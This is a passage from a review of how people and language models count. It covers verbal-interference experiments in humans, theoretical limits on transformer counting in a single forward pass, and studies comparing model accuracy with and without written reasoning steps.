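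The third experiment, with 24 Stanford undergraduates, used two memory tasks instead. The verbal task showed consonants, and the spatial task showed blue squares in a 4 × 4 grid. The items appeared one at a time for a fifth of a second each, with a tenth of a second between them. After the other task on each trial, the student recalled the letters or positions in any order.

Frank and colleagues first set the difficulty separately for each student. While holding letters or positions in mind, the student searched a screen of 24 letters for an L among Ts. The string to remember grew by one item after two fully correct trials in a row and shrank by one after any error. This rule settles at the length where a person gets about 71% of trials right, because the chance of two correct trials in a row is then about one half (0.71²). The loads averaged 5.3 letters and 5.0 positions. Students searched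 equally fast and almost equally accurately under both, taking 2.46 seconds on average.

The students then did a computer version of the cup task under these loads. Dots appeared one at a time near the middle of the screen, each for half a second with a quarter-second gap, slow enough to count. The students pressed the space bar to produce a row with the same number of dots, and could delete dots if they made too many. Most trials had between 1 and 10 dots.

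Participants were right on 86% of trials while remembering positions and 72% while remembering letters, so errors were twice as common with letters. The gap widened as the number of dots grew. Under the spatial load, the COV fell with larger numbers, as expected when people count, but it stayed flat under the verbal load. Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern in a further experiment with 20 people, which matched the memory tasks without the visual search.

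This is much better evidence than the first experiment for a specific role of language. Because slips can produce a flat line on the measure described above, the fall under the spatial load is more informative than the flat line under the verbal one. The average COV under the verbal load was only 0.07, half the figure for the cup in the first experiment. The students may have estimated unusually well, or they may have counted on some trials even while holding the letters in mind. (Frank and colleagues also removed outlying answers here, which lowers the COV.)

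The figures above exclude the 47.5% of trials on which a student recalled the letters or positions wrongly. Frank and colleagues dropped these trials, which made up 58.4% of those with letters and 36.7% of those with positions, because the student might have ignored the memory task in order to count. Such a large and uneven exclusion could distort a comparison. When they put all the trials back, however, the verbal load still reduced accuracy more as the number of dots grew, and the effect was still statistically significant. They give no separate COV figures for the full data.

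The uneven exclusions are also consistent with counting and remembering letters competing for the same resource, with each damaging the other. Students had remembered letters and positions about equally well during the visual search, but they forgot the letters much more often during the number task. However, the number trials could last longer than the searches, and letters may fade from memory faster than positions.

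### Exact numbers without words

Frank and colleagues argue that number words help in two ways. Reciting them in order gives people a routine for going through the items, and the last word stores the result. A tally board, a knotted cord or an abacus can also do both jobs and keep an exact count without words, as long as the object is still there when someone needs the number.

People who use a "mental abacus" don't even need the object. They learn arithmetic on a physical abacus and later calculate by imagining its beads. Frank and Barner tested practised users and found that a verbal second task did little to disrupt their exact calculations, so exact numbers don't always require words. Verbal interference experiments show that most people use words to keep an exact count and have no equally good method ready when they can't use them, though training can apparently supply one.

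Moving ordinary objects around can also reduce the harm from keeping speech busy. In *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2016), 52 students added up eleven single-digit numbers, with and without repeating "the". When they had to keep their hands flat on the table, repeating "the" reduced their accuracy from 56.0% to 26.9%. When they could move wooden tokens with the numbers on them, accuracy fell only from 63.5% to 44.6%.

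Moving a token marks its number as done and lets people put convenient pairs together, such as 8 and 7, so they have less to remember. Some of the tokens' protection against errors may also have come from the extra time people took. Repeating "the" slowed them from about 37 seconds to 51 when they used tokens, but only from 38 to 42 when they kept their hands still. The difference between the drops in accuracy with and without tokens was only just significant (p = 0.049).

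The experiment included no second task without words, so it can't show how much of the loss came from occupying speech. When students kept their hands still, repeating "the" also reduced accuracy more for those who were more anxious about mathematics. This is a reason to match difficulty for each person, as Frank and colleagues did.

Some arithmetic operations may depend on speech more than others. Lee and Kang had people repeat a nonsense string while calculating and found that this impaired multiplication but not subtraction. A visual and spatial task did not impair multiplication. One explanation is that people memorize multiplication tables as phrases but subtract by working with the quantities themselves.

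Having to produce the answer might also explain Lee and Kang's result, so Moeller, Klein and colleagues (2011) removed that step in *Representation of Multiplication Facts*. They showed 12 students three numbers and asked whether the middle one was exactly halfway between the others. Students were faster when all three came from the same multiplication table, as 21, 24 and 27 do, although the task didn't call for multiplication. Repeating "pataka" reduced this advantage. Moeller and colleagues conclude that people store multiplication facts at least partly in verbal form.

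The step they removed can fail even when the calculation is correct. They describe a patient with a brain tumour who, given 4 + 5, said "eight" and wrote 5, but picked out 9 from a list of possible answers. Frank and colleagues avoided this problem differently, by having people answer with balloons or dots rather than number words.

### How completely does a second task block inner speech?

In the counting studies, people repeated "the", alternated letters, shadowed the news or remembered consonants. De Livio and colleagues found as much variety in the wider literature when they reviewed 147 studies of articulatory suppression, mostly from the past decade. Participants repeated anything from "la" to "December" to "753". Some spoke aloud, while others whispered, mouthed the words or said them silently, so the experimenter couldn't check that they were doing it. Some kept to a beat and others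 set their own pace. Researchers rarely justified their choice of words by predicting its effects, and none of the studies tested whether long words interfere more than short ones.

Repeating a syllable twice a second takes more effort than repeating it once a second, so a faster rate needs a harder control task. Repeating a number might confuse people about the count as well as occupy their speech. Two experiments that both use articulatory suppression may therefore produce effects of different sizes for reasons unrelated to counting.

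Suppression also leaves some inner speech intact. In *Phonological recoding under articulatory suppression*, Norris, Butterfield and colleagues (2017) had people read and remember lists of words while looking for pairs that rhymed or sounded identical. This requires working out a word's sound from its spelling, which suppression should prevent. People still did well above chance, although suppression made them more likely to accept pairs that only look as if they rhyme, such as "give" and "five". Moeller and colleagues expected suppression to weaken the phonological loop without shutting it down. If people can still work out how a word sounds, some can probably still bring the next number word to mind, which would help explain why the English speakers were right so often with the cup.

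This makes negative results hard to interpret. If someone counts just as well while repeating "the", counting may not need words, or the person may still have had enough inner speech to keep count. A positive result is easier to interpret if the study includes a suitable control. For this reason, *Verbal interference paradigms* (Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan, 2023), a systematic review of the role of language in many kinds of task, includes only studies with a control task alongside the verbal interference, 101 in all.

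People can also change their method when a second task gets in the way. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a published lecture, describes experiments in which people judged whether sums such as 7 + 4 = 12 were correct. Without interference, many counted up from 7. When they had a second task or had to repeat a word, fewer reported counting and more reported recalling the answer. The lecture uses this switch to help explain why their arithmetic didn't get worse. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have missed the switch and concluded that these people had never relied on counting.

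## Mathematical limits on counting without writing

A language model that answers with a single token must do all its counting in one forward pass over the question, and mathematicians can prove results about what a single pass can compute. Inner speech in people is harder to rule out. Someone who repeats "the" to suppress it while counting may still keep some going, and an experimenter can't tell how much.

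### Counting with an average

A mechanism called attention moves information between positions in a text. For each position, the network scores that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions.

Averaging over a string of digits loses its length. For example, half the digits are ones in both "10" and "1100". In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that a network that only averages over the whole text, with no information about position, can't tell such strings apart and so can't count. The proof doesn't apply to language models, because they receive information about position. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out that marking a single position is enough to avoid this limit.

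Suppose a row holds n items and one marker, such as a token that opens every text, and attention gives them all the same score s. Each score enters the weights as eˢ, so the marker's share of the average is

eˢ / (n eˢ + eˢ) = 1 / (n + 1)

If a layer averages equally over one marker and n items, and the marker holds a 1 in a slot where the items hold a 0, the average in that slot is x = 1/(n + 1). A later part of the same layer can then recover the count, n = 1/x − 1. The items are processed in parallel, so counting seventy takes no more steps than counting seven.

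The weakness is that the shares crowd together as the row gets longer:

1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2) = 1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

The shares for 10 and 11 items differ by about 0.0076, those for 100 and 101 by about 0.0001, and those for 1,000 and 1,001 by about 0.000001. Telling adjacent counts apart therefore takes roughly a hundred times the resolution when there are ten times as many items.

Many models work with numbers in a format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. If the network rounded the marker's share to that format and did everything else exactly, 189 and 190 items would be the first consecutive counts with the same share. A heavier marker would spread the shares further apart. If it weighs as much as 100 items, its share is 100/(n + 100), and the shares for 100 and 101 items differ by 0.0025 instead of 0.0001. This helps against random noise but makes rounding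 worse, because the shares are larger and bfloat16 values are closest together near zero. The shares for 69 and 70 items would already round to the same value.

Counting one kind of item in a mixed sequence requires two shares of attention, one for the matching tokens and one for a single marker token. If 3 of 10 tokens match and one is the marker, equal attention gives 3/10 to the matches and 1/10 to the marker. If 3 of 20 match, the shares are 3/20 and 1/20. The ratio of the two shares is 3 in both cases, which is the number of matches. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* proposes this as a way trained networks could do such counting.

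### Many kinds of item in a limited space

Yehudai and colleagues study how hard it is to count one kind of token among many. Their main task is to count how often the last token of a sequence appears in that sequence. Let n be the length of the sequence, m the number of different tokens that could appear, and d the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

If the embedding dimension d is at least the vocabulary size m, each kind of token can have its own dimension. Attending equally to every token then produces a histogram, and one layer can solve the task perfectly for a given sequence length n. If d is smaller than m, tokens have to share dimensions, and each count is distorted by the others. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when m is at least 2d, this method's error on some inputs grows at least as fast as √n.

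Another method avoids the histogram by attending only to tokens that match the last one. Give matching tokens a score of T and all others a score of 0. If there are c matches, each one gets a weight of

eᵀ / (c eᵀ + (n − c)) ≈ 1/c

The approximation holds only if eᵀ is much larger than the length n, so T must grow with the logarithm of n. The last token's position serves as the marker, and the network reads 1/c from it and inverts that value to get c. This works even when d is far smaller than m, but Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the layer that computes 1/x must be about as wide as n to distinguish neighbouring counts. A network of fixed size that counts this way therefore fails beyond some length.

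They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on the method. Assume that the token representations have a size of at most R, that the matrices inside attention stretch their input by at most K₁, and that the remaining parts of each layer magnify differences by at most K₂. For a network with L layers and H attention heads (separate attention averages) per layer, some sequence of N + 1 tokens then produces an error of at least

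N/2 − (H K₁ K₂)ᴸ × R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

The proof compares two rows that end in the same token. In one, the N tokens before it all match it. In the other, they are all copies of a different token with a very similar representation. The correct answers differ by N, but the network receives nearly identical numbers, and the assumptions limit how far it can pull them apart. By the formula, more kinds of token make the guaranteed error larger and more dimensions make it smaller. (The paper's text says that m^(1/d) approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows, but it moves away from 1.)

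The theorem shows how limits scale, but it gives little information about where they lie for an actual model. With realistic values of 100,000 tokens, 4,096 dimensions and R = 1, the formula would guarantee an error only for rows of more than about 710 items if layers didn't magnify differences at all. If each of 32 layers could double a difference, the threshold would rise to about three trillion. The theorem also concerns telling kinds of token apart, which isn't the difficulty in a row that contains only the letter a.

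Finding the count of the most frequent token is harder, because the network has to track every kind of token at once. For a single layer, Yehudai and colleagues prove that d × h × p must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of m and n, where h is the number of heads and p is the number of bits per number. If the first half of a sequence lists one set of names and the second half lists another, the highest count is 2 when the sets share a name and 1 otherwise. Determining whether they share a name requires passing about as many bits between the halves as there are names, and attention can pass only about d × h × p bits. With 4,096 dimensions, 32 heads and 16 bits per number, that is roughly two million bits. The proof doesn't extend to networks with more than one layer.

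### When one more item makes no difference

In a row of identical items, adding another barely changes the average. Barbero and colleagues turn this into a theorem about what they call representational collapse. They compare a sequence with the same sequence after its last token has been repeated once more. If all the representations stay within fixed bounds and information about position fades to nothing with distance, the difference between the network's final internal states for the two sequences shrinks toward zero as the sequences grow. Because computers round numbers, the two states become identical at some finite length. The model must then give both sequences the same count, so at least one answer is wrong.

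Barbero and colleagues tested Gemma 7B, an older Google model, on rows of ones. They found that once a row had about 50 ones, adding another changed the final state by close to the smallest difference the number format could register. Rows of varied digits had to be longer to reach that point. When they asked the model to copy a row of ones, a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct.

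The theorem doesn't give a length at which collapse happens, and collapse might be avoided where its assumptions don't hold. Barbero and colleagues show that the attention weights for 1010… and 0101… don't converge, so a different way of encoding position might prevent collapse. A row with commas doesn't quite fit the theorem either, because its last token isn't simply repeated. Barbero and colleagues also say that the problem persists when a model reasons in writing. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it describes sequences that end in the repeated token, and a written list puts other tokens at the end.

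### Counting doesn't need a long chain of steps

Zhang and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the fixed number of layers. They argued that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can't count using its internal states alone, because counting one item at a time takes more steps as the number of items grows.

The argument relies on Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a circuit from a class called TC⁰ can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, provided that the bits the transformer uses for each number grow only with the logarithm of the input length. (Storing a count of up to 1,000 takes 10 bits.) A TC⁰ circuit can grow wider with longer inputs, but its depth stays the same.

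TC⁰ circuits can count because they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task* that such a gate makes it possible to count within a single layer of the circuit. With seven switches as inputs, a majority gate tests whether at least four are on. Adding four inputs fixed at 0 makes eleven, so the gate needs six ones and tests whether at least six switches are on. If the four extra inputs are fixed at 1 instead, it tests whether at least two are on. A circuit can test every threshold at once, and the count is the highest threshold that is met.

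Placing one forward pass inside TC⁰ doesn't show that counting needs written steps. It also doesn't show that every transformer can count, because the proof shows only that TC⁰ circuits can simulate transformers, not the reverse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hand-set weights can count in one pass, but they object that this isn't inductive counting, in which each number comes from the one before. That describes the method fairly, but a total can be correct without induction.

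He and colleagues place transformers in a weaker class, AC⁰, if their precision stays at a fixed number of bits however long the input gets. AC⁰ has no majority gates and can't count rows of unlimited length exactly. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so they must fail once rows are long enough, but this doesn't establish whether they can count rows of 50 or 500.

Some tasks seem to need many steps in a row. In one task used by He and colleagues, each token rearranges five objects, and the model must give their final order. If a widely believed but unproven conjecture is true, no shallow circuit does better than guessing when the sequence is long and random. Small networks that wrote down the current order after each token solved the task at every length, while those that answered directly failed once the sequence was too long for their depth. He and colleagues call the best accuracy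 a shallow circuit can reach on a task its "ceiling", and prove that a model can't stay above it without the content of its written steps. For exact counting at logarithmic precision, the ceiling is 100%, so their theorem doesn't imply that a model must lose accuracy when it counts without that content.

### What each written token adds

Written steps do make transformers more powerful in general. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measure the gain by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input:

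| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, and machines with counters |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume small changes to the standard architecture and an idealised form of attention that gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest. The claim that one step per item adds power also depends on the conjecture about shallow circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with an earlier example, a problem in modular arithmetic that transformers can solve with written steps and probably can't without them. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results without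 written steps still stay inside TC⁰, while unlimited steps let a transformer simulate any computer program. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues showing that, at a fixed precision, steps also let a network with few layers solve problems that would otherwise need many.

For counting, the extra power takes a simple form. Write cₜ for the total after item t:

c₀ = 0, cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + 1

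In a mixed row, the model adds 1 only if item t is of the right kind. A transformer that writes a numbered list reads the previous count, cₜ₋₁, from the last numeral it wrote. Each line takes the same small amount of work however long the row is, so the number of layers no longer limits the count. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that retrieve the previous step in this way in networks trained to write out steps. These "iteration heads" attend to "Step 4" when the network writes "Step 5".

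Numerals also help with precision. The marker's shares for 100 and 101 items are about 0.0099 and 0.0098, so a little noise can make them hard to tell apart. The written numerals 100 and 101 are separate symbols, so a small disturbance in one line doesn't affect the next unless it produces the wrong symbol.

To continue the recurrence, the model still has to find the next item, and it has to stop after the last one. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the network looks up stored information by its exact position in the sequence, using the same pairs of shares as before. It rescales pairs like (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) to the same length, which makes them identical, so they can serve as an address for "3". The network can then tell identical items apart by their positions. But the addresses for 100 and 101 differ in direction by only about 0.0001 radians, so long rows again require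 high precision. A trained model may not have such exact addresses, which would fit Dai and Fan's explanation that a written note can't be tied to one item among identical ones.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an account of what noise does over a long task. They assume that small errors in attention build up with the length c of the task and produce a wrong token once their combined size crosses a threshold. In their formula, r measures the noise and a second number measures how many directions an error can take. With two directions, it reduces to

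accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at a length of 10, 98% at 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A small, constant source of noise can therefore have little effect on short tasks but cause most attempts at long ones to fail. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three models, using about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. It matched the results well in most cases, with some systematic deviations and one outright failure. All three models had reasoning mode on, so writing out steps evidently doesn't remove this kind of error. However, the formula isn't a theorem, and Raju and Netrapalli estimate r from each model's own results.

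### When a token hides several letters

All of these arguments assume that the network receives one token per item. When a tokenizer merges several letters into one token, the network must have learned in training how many of each letter that token contains. In Zhang and colleagues' example, "strawberry", a model that hasn't learned how many r's are in the token "str" will get the wrong count even if it adds correctly.

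In 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini with written steps reached 96.8% accuracy on 10 to 20 separate letters, but only 45.7% when the letters ran together. Accuracy was 58.4% with only spaces between the letters and 55.4% with only commas. A space or comma often merges with the letter next to it into a new token, so the researchers also put quotation marks around each letter to keep it separate.

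Even when each letter in a string of 30 to 40 had its own token, the model counted the letter a correctly 56.1% of the time and b 70.8%, although the task is the same for both. Later work still treats tokenization as part of the explanation. Dai and Fan cite two 2025 studies, by Cosma and colleagues and by Xu and Ma, that attribute failures on single words and short lists to tokenization. Dai and Fan's own tests used rows with a separator between items, and every model whose limit they could determine still eventually miscounted.

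Dai and Fan also measured how much the format matters by giving 16 models the same task with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of counting capacity, and differences between formats for only 6%. Among six models with similar capacities, the shares were 39% for models and 30% for formats. Format therefore matters most when comparing models that count about equally well. The format shares include every effect of changing the symbols, not just tokenization.

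### Whether training finds the method

A proof that some setting of a network's weights can count doesn't show that training will find those weights. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), Chang and Bisk trained small transformers to count up to 50 identical letters and tested them on 51 to 100. They needed to teach the larger numerals without showing the larger quantities, but adding the sequence 1, 2, 3 up to 100 to the training data wasn't enough. The networks learned to recite the sequence perfectly and still got none of the larger counts right.

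Chang and Bisk then started some rows partway through the count, so that a network might be given 45 and have to continue with 46, 47 and so on. The training rows now included every numeral up to 100 but never had more than 50 letters. Four-layer networks were 46% to 99% accurate on longer rows, depending on how they encoded position, even in the best of five training runs. The version that reached 99% failed when the test rows were four times as long as those in training. Older recurrent networks managed the task with a single layer.

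Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count. The errors of those trained on 50-token sequences grew rapidly as the test sequences got longer than that. In a separate comparison at a fixed length, accuracy fell as the number of token types grew. Using more layers and heads delayed the drop but didn't prevent it.

The models people use differ in training, architecture and rounding from both the idealised networks in the proofs and these small networks. Dai and Fan conclude that no theoretical result predicts or rules out correct counting at any given length, so they measured each model's capacity directly.

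## Comparisons of models with and without written steps

Researchers can also compare the same model's results with and without written steps. These comparisons test whether the model needs the steps to count and whether they help, but not whether it uses the steps it writes to reach its answer.

The results so far seem to disagree. When models counted sentences scattered through a long text, reasoning before answering raised their accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. When they counted identical letters in a row, reasoning did not change the median result. The studies used different items, prompts and limits on reply length, and they differed in how well they kept models from writing steps in the no-steps condition.

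### Asking a model not to count

The simplest way to get a direct answer is to ask for one. Hou and colleagues tested five large models with four prompts:

- The explicit prompt told the model to write numbers, markers or other symbols to keep track.
- The spontaneous prompt said nothing about how to count.
- The mental prompt allowed counting "in your mind" but no written marks.
- The forbidden prompt ruled out both counting and written marks.

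Each model did two tasks, with targets from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. In the naming task, the model read a repeated letter or word, such as "table table table", and stated how many times it appeared. In the production task, the model wrote a letter or word a given number of times. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the target, so an answer of 45 or 55 for a target of 50 is an error of 10%.

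| Model | Explicit | Spontaneous | Mental | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 69% | 103% | 132% |
| QwQ-32B | 138% | 171% | 90% | 79% |

Errors can exceed 100% because a model can write several times the correct number of items. Under the explicit prompt, the best models were almost always exactly right in the production task but not in the naming task. Under the other three prompts, no model was reliable at either task. Models rarely counted in writing unless told to. In the production task, only one trial under the spontaneous prompt, by Gemini, included a systematic written count.

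GPT-5 did about equally well under all four prompts, but this doesn't show that it can count without written steps. It is a reasoning model, and Hou and colleagues report no reasoning setting for it or for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so both could have kept a tally in hidden reasoning under every prompt. QwQ also reasoned before answering, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Its large errors are partly copying errors. Under the explicit prompt it made 57 errors in the production task, which Hou and colleagues attribute to slips in copying items from its reasoning into its answer.

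The remaining models, GPT-4.1 and Llama, have no reasoning mode. GPT-4.1's error rose from 2% under the explicit prompt to 8% under the forbidden one, and Llama's from 21% to 132%. Written marks can't account for the whole difference, because GPT-4.1's error was twice as large under the forbidden prompt as under the mental one, and both prompts ruled out marks. The instruction not to count may itself lead a model to give a rougher estimate.

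Switching reasoning off doesn't guarantee a direct answer. Dai and Fan told every model to return a single integer with no explanation. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reasoning off but still wrote out its counting in 400 of 460 replies, until a limit of 128 tokens cut it short. Its measured capacity was between 39 and 65 items, depending on the answer format. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it reached 320 to 424. Using the higher range as its capacity for direct answers would greatly overstate that capacity.

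### Identical letters and scattered sentences

To measure counting capacity, Dai and Fan asked each model how many times "a" occurred in a row of a's separated by commas. They started with one letter and added one at a time until the model was clearly wrong more often than right. The first error would be a poor measure of capacity, because in 284 of 296 runs the model later answered correctly for a longer row. Repeat runs of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models are weak evidence that their capacities differ.

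Capacities vary widely around the median of 50 items, and newer models don't reliably do better than older ones. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 92, GPT-5.6 Sol 96, Claude Opus 5 179, GPT-5.4 208, Claude Fable 5 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 352. From the earliest release year to the latest, the median rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models can take in grew about 80-fold.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 raises the possibility that many of the models in Dai and Fan's 77 comparisons counted in writing whether reasoning was on or off. This is unlikely for a typical pair, which used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. If the 8,192-token limit included reasoning, a pair with that ratio used at most about 37 tokens with reasoning off, too few to number 50 letters.

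The effect also varied between models, even though the median change was zero. Among the models that Dai and Fan ran on their own machines, reasoning raised capacity by 64% in one and 113% in another, and left it unchanged in two. It lowered capacity by 40% in a fifth model, which kept recounting the row in groups until it ran out of tokens.

Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, found a similar pattern with lists of one repeated word, such as "apple, apple, apple". Adding "Let's count step by step" to the prompt hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy on 81 to 90 words (18% without it, 16% with it). It lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on 11 to 20 words from 80% to 29%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on 51 to 60 words from 52% to 95%.

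The gains are much larger when the items differ from one another and are surrounded by other text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted 1 to 20 records into essays by the investor Paul Graham and asked models how many records there were. Each record gave a score for a different city, as in "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." The passages were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long, with 30 passages for each combination of length and count.

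In the shortest passages, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Shan and colleagues compared direct answers with reasoning in 12 groups. Ten groups used the same model with reasoning on and off. The other two paired separately trained versions of a model, so differences in training may have contributed to their gains. Averaged over all passages and counts, accuracy was higher with reasoning in every group. The gains ranged from 28 points for the Ministral pair (from 50.1% to 78.1%) to 63 points for Qwen3-14B (from 35.5% to 98.6%).

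Reasoning became less reliable in long passages. With reasoning on, Gemma-4-E4B found all five records every time in passages of 1,000 tokens but only 43% of the time in passages of 20,000. When a passage of 100,000 tokens contained a single record, Qwen3-32B was right 14 times out of 30 with reasoning and 22 times without it. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, usually because it was repeating phrases.

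### How slips add up over a list

Shan and colleagues explain the errors that remain with a simple model. Suppose a language model goes through the text looking for one record after another, and each search fails with probability g. If the failures are independent, all N searches succeed with probability

accuracy = (1 − g)ᴺ

A small chance of failure matters more as the list gets longer:

| Chance of failure at each record | 3 records | 10 records | 20 records |
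|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 15% | 61% | 20% | 4% |

While N × g is small, the loss in accuracy is close to N × g. A 1% chance of failure on each record lowers accuracy by about 10 points over ten records. Gemma-4-E4B roughly matches the bottom row in passages of 20,000 tokens, where its accuracy of 43% with five records implies a g of about 15%. At that g, the formula would give it almost no chance of counting twenty records correctly.

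Shan and colleagues added a fixed chance of failure that doesn't depend on N and fitted the formula to the median accuracies across their models. To check the fit, they left out one count at a time and predicted its accuracy from the others. The predictions were typically off by about 4 points. The fit doesn't prove that the searches fail independently. Also, g doesn't directly measure missed records, because it comes from final answers and also covers cases such as running out of tokens. The formula doesn't account for errors that cancel, as when a model misses one record and counts another twice.

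For direct answers, Shan and colleagues assumed that the model estimates the number, with a standard deviation of w × N, as in human estimation. An answer is right if the estimate lies within half an item of the true number. This assumption fits the results less well. A w of 0.13 gives the observed accuracy of 30% at ten records, but it also gives 80% at three, where the median in short passages was 100%, and 15% at twenty, where the median was 0%. Their predictions of accuracy at counts left out of the fit were typically off by about 15 percentage points.

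The formula for step-by-step searches also fails for identical letters. A capacity of 50 means that accuracy crosses 50% at 50 letters, which would require a g of about 1.4%. Accuracy should then fall slowly, from 80% at about 16 letters to 20% at about 116. In the models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over only about a tenth of the capacity, or about five letters for a capacity of 50. Independent slips at each letter can't explain why accuracy stays high up to some length and then drops so suddenly.

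### Why reasoning helps with one task more than the other

The results conflict partly because the studies tested counts of different sizes. Shan and colleagues stopped at 20 records, while the median model in Dai and Fan's study could count 50 identical letters. Most models can already count 20 identical letters without reasoning, but direct answers are usually wrong for 20 scattered records, so reasoning has much more room to improve them.

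Models also generally seem to have trouble picking items out from others when they answer directly. Dai and Fan gave six models sequences that mixed the target item with others. Even at counts well within the models' capacities for identical items, only 10% to 48% of their direct answers were right. This helps explain why reasoning produced such large gains on scattered records, but not why it so rarely takes a model from counting 50 identical letters to counting 500.

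The prompts are unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. Dai and Fan asked for only a number, while Shan and colleagues asked the models to reason concisely and stop once they had the count. Dai and Fan's prompt might have discouraged reasoning, but their models still used hundreds of times as many tokens with reasoning on as with it off.

Token limits don't explain the conflict either. Dai and Fan allowed twice as many tokens as Shan and colleagues. Sixteen of Dai and Fan's models still ran out of tokens with reasoning on, so they retested these with four times the limit. These models' capacity rose by a median of about twelve items, and the median difference between reasoning on and off went from zero to one. Ten of the sixteen still ran out, so their true capacities may be higher.

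Limits on reply length could matter more in the naming task of Hou and colleagues, where replies about letters had at most 256 tokens. A numbered list of 100 letters would need about 400 tokens if the numeral, full stop, letter and line break on each line took one token each.

Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can tie it to a particular item. This fits the scattered records, since a model that has written "Seoul, 86" can find that sentence again. In a row of identical letters, the model can tell the items apart only by position.

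Dai and Fan's tests with moving objects support this. They described a series of swaps among four objects and asked 13 models where the objects had ended up, with reasoning on and off, as in their counting tests. Reasoning raised the number of swaps that 12 of the models could handle, and the median increase across the group was 4.6-fold. Their capacity for counting letters rose only 1.07-fold. Each swap names the objects involved, so a model can write down the current arrangement and find the next swap. But tracking swaps may also need more consecutive steps than counting does, so the extra forward passes alone might explain some of the gain.

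The results from Hou and colleagues' two tasks also fit the explanation. Models that were poor at counting a row of identical words could write a row of the right length if they numbered the words as they wrote. Under the explicit prompt, GPT-4.1 made only three errors in the production task and Llama made only one. The items were identical in both the naming and production tasks, but in the production task the model wrote each item next to its number and stopped at the target, so it didn't have to match its numbers to a row that someone else had written.

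Some models try to get around this by copying the row out and numbering the copy, but an error in the copy can make the count wrong. In one naming reply, GPT-4.1 copied out a row of u's, correctly counted 32 in its copy and answered 32. Every target was a multiple of ten, so the copy must have been wrong. Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy a row of identical items, and both made errors once the row was longer than a few hundred items. Both models could still copy longer rows than they could count, so copying errors can't fully explain their counting errors.

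If written steps need distinguishable items to refer to, lists of different items should also be easier to count than lists of identical ones. Hou and colleagues found identical items slightly harder for the models as a group, especially in the naming task, and suggest that this is because they are harder to tell apart. GPT-5 made no errors with varied items under the explicit and spontaneous prompts, but was off by an average of 5% with identical ones. Models still had trouble with varied lists without the explicit prompt, so distinct items evidently aren't enough unless the model also uses them in what it writes.

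Some models can also count identical items by writing out steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose by 43 points when it counted 51 to 60 repeated words step by step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted several hundred letters when it had room to write. These models must therefore be able to use position to keep their place. The explanation is more plausible as a reason why identical items are harder to count in writing than as a reason why they can't be counted that way.

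### Dividing the list

Marking off parts of a long list should help a model that loses its place while counting. Hasani and colleagues put vertical bars into lists of a repeated word, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple". Each part was small enough for the models to count directly, with 6 to 9 words for the smaller models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one condition, the model wrote the count for each part ("part1: 3, part2: 2") and then the total. In another, it gave only the total.

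| Model and length of list | Undivided, direct | Undivided, with steps | Divided, direct | Divided, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 11 to 20 | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 41 to 50 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, 91 to 100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91 to 100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 41 to 50 | 4% | 5% | 75% | 52% |

Most of the models did much better only with both the bars and the written steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on divided lists even when it gave only the total. Hasani and colleagues don't report its reasoning setting, so it may have counted the parts in hidden reasoning.

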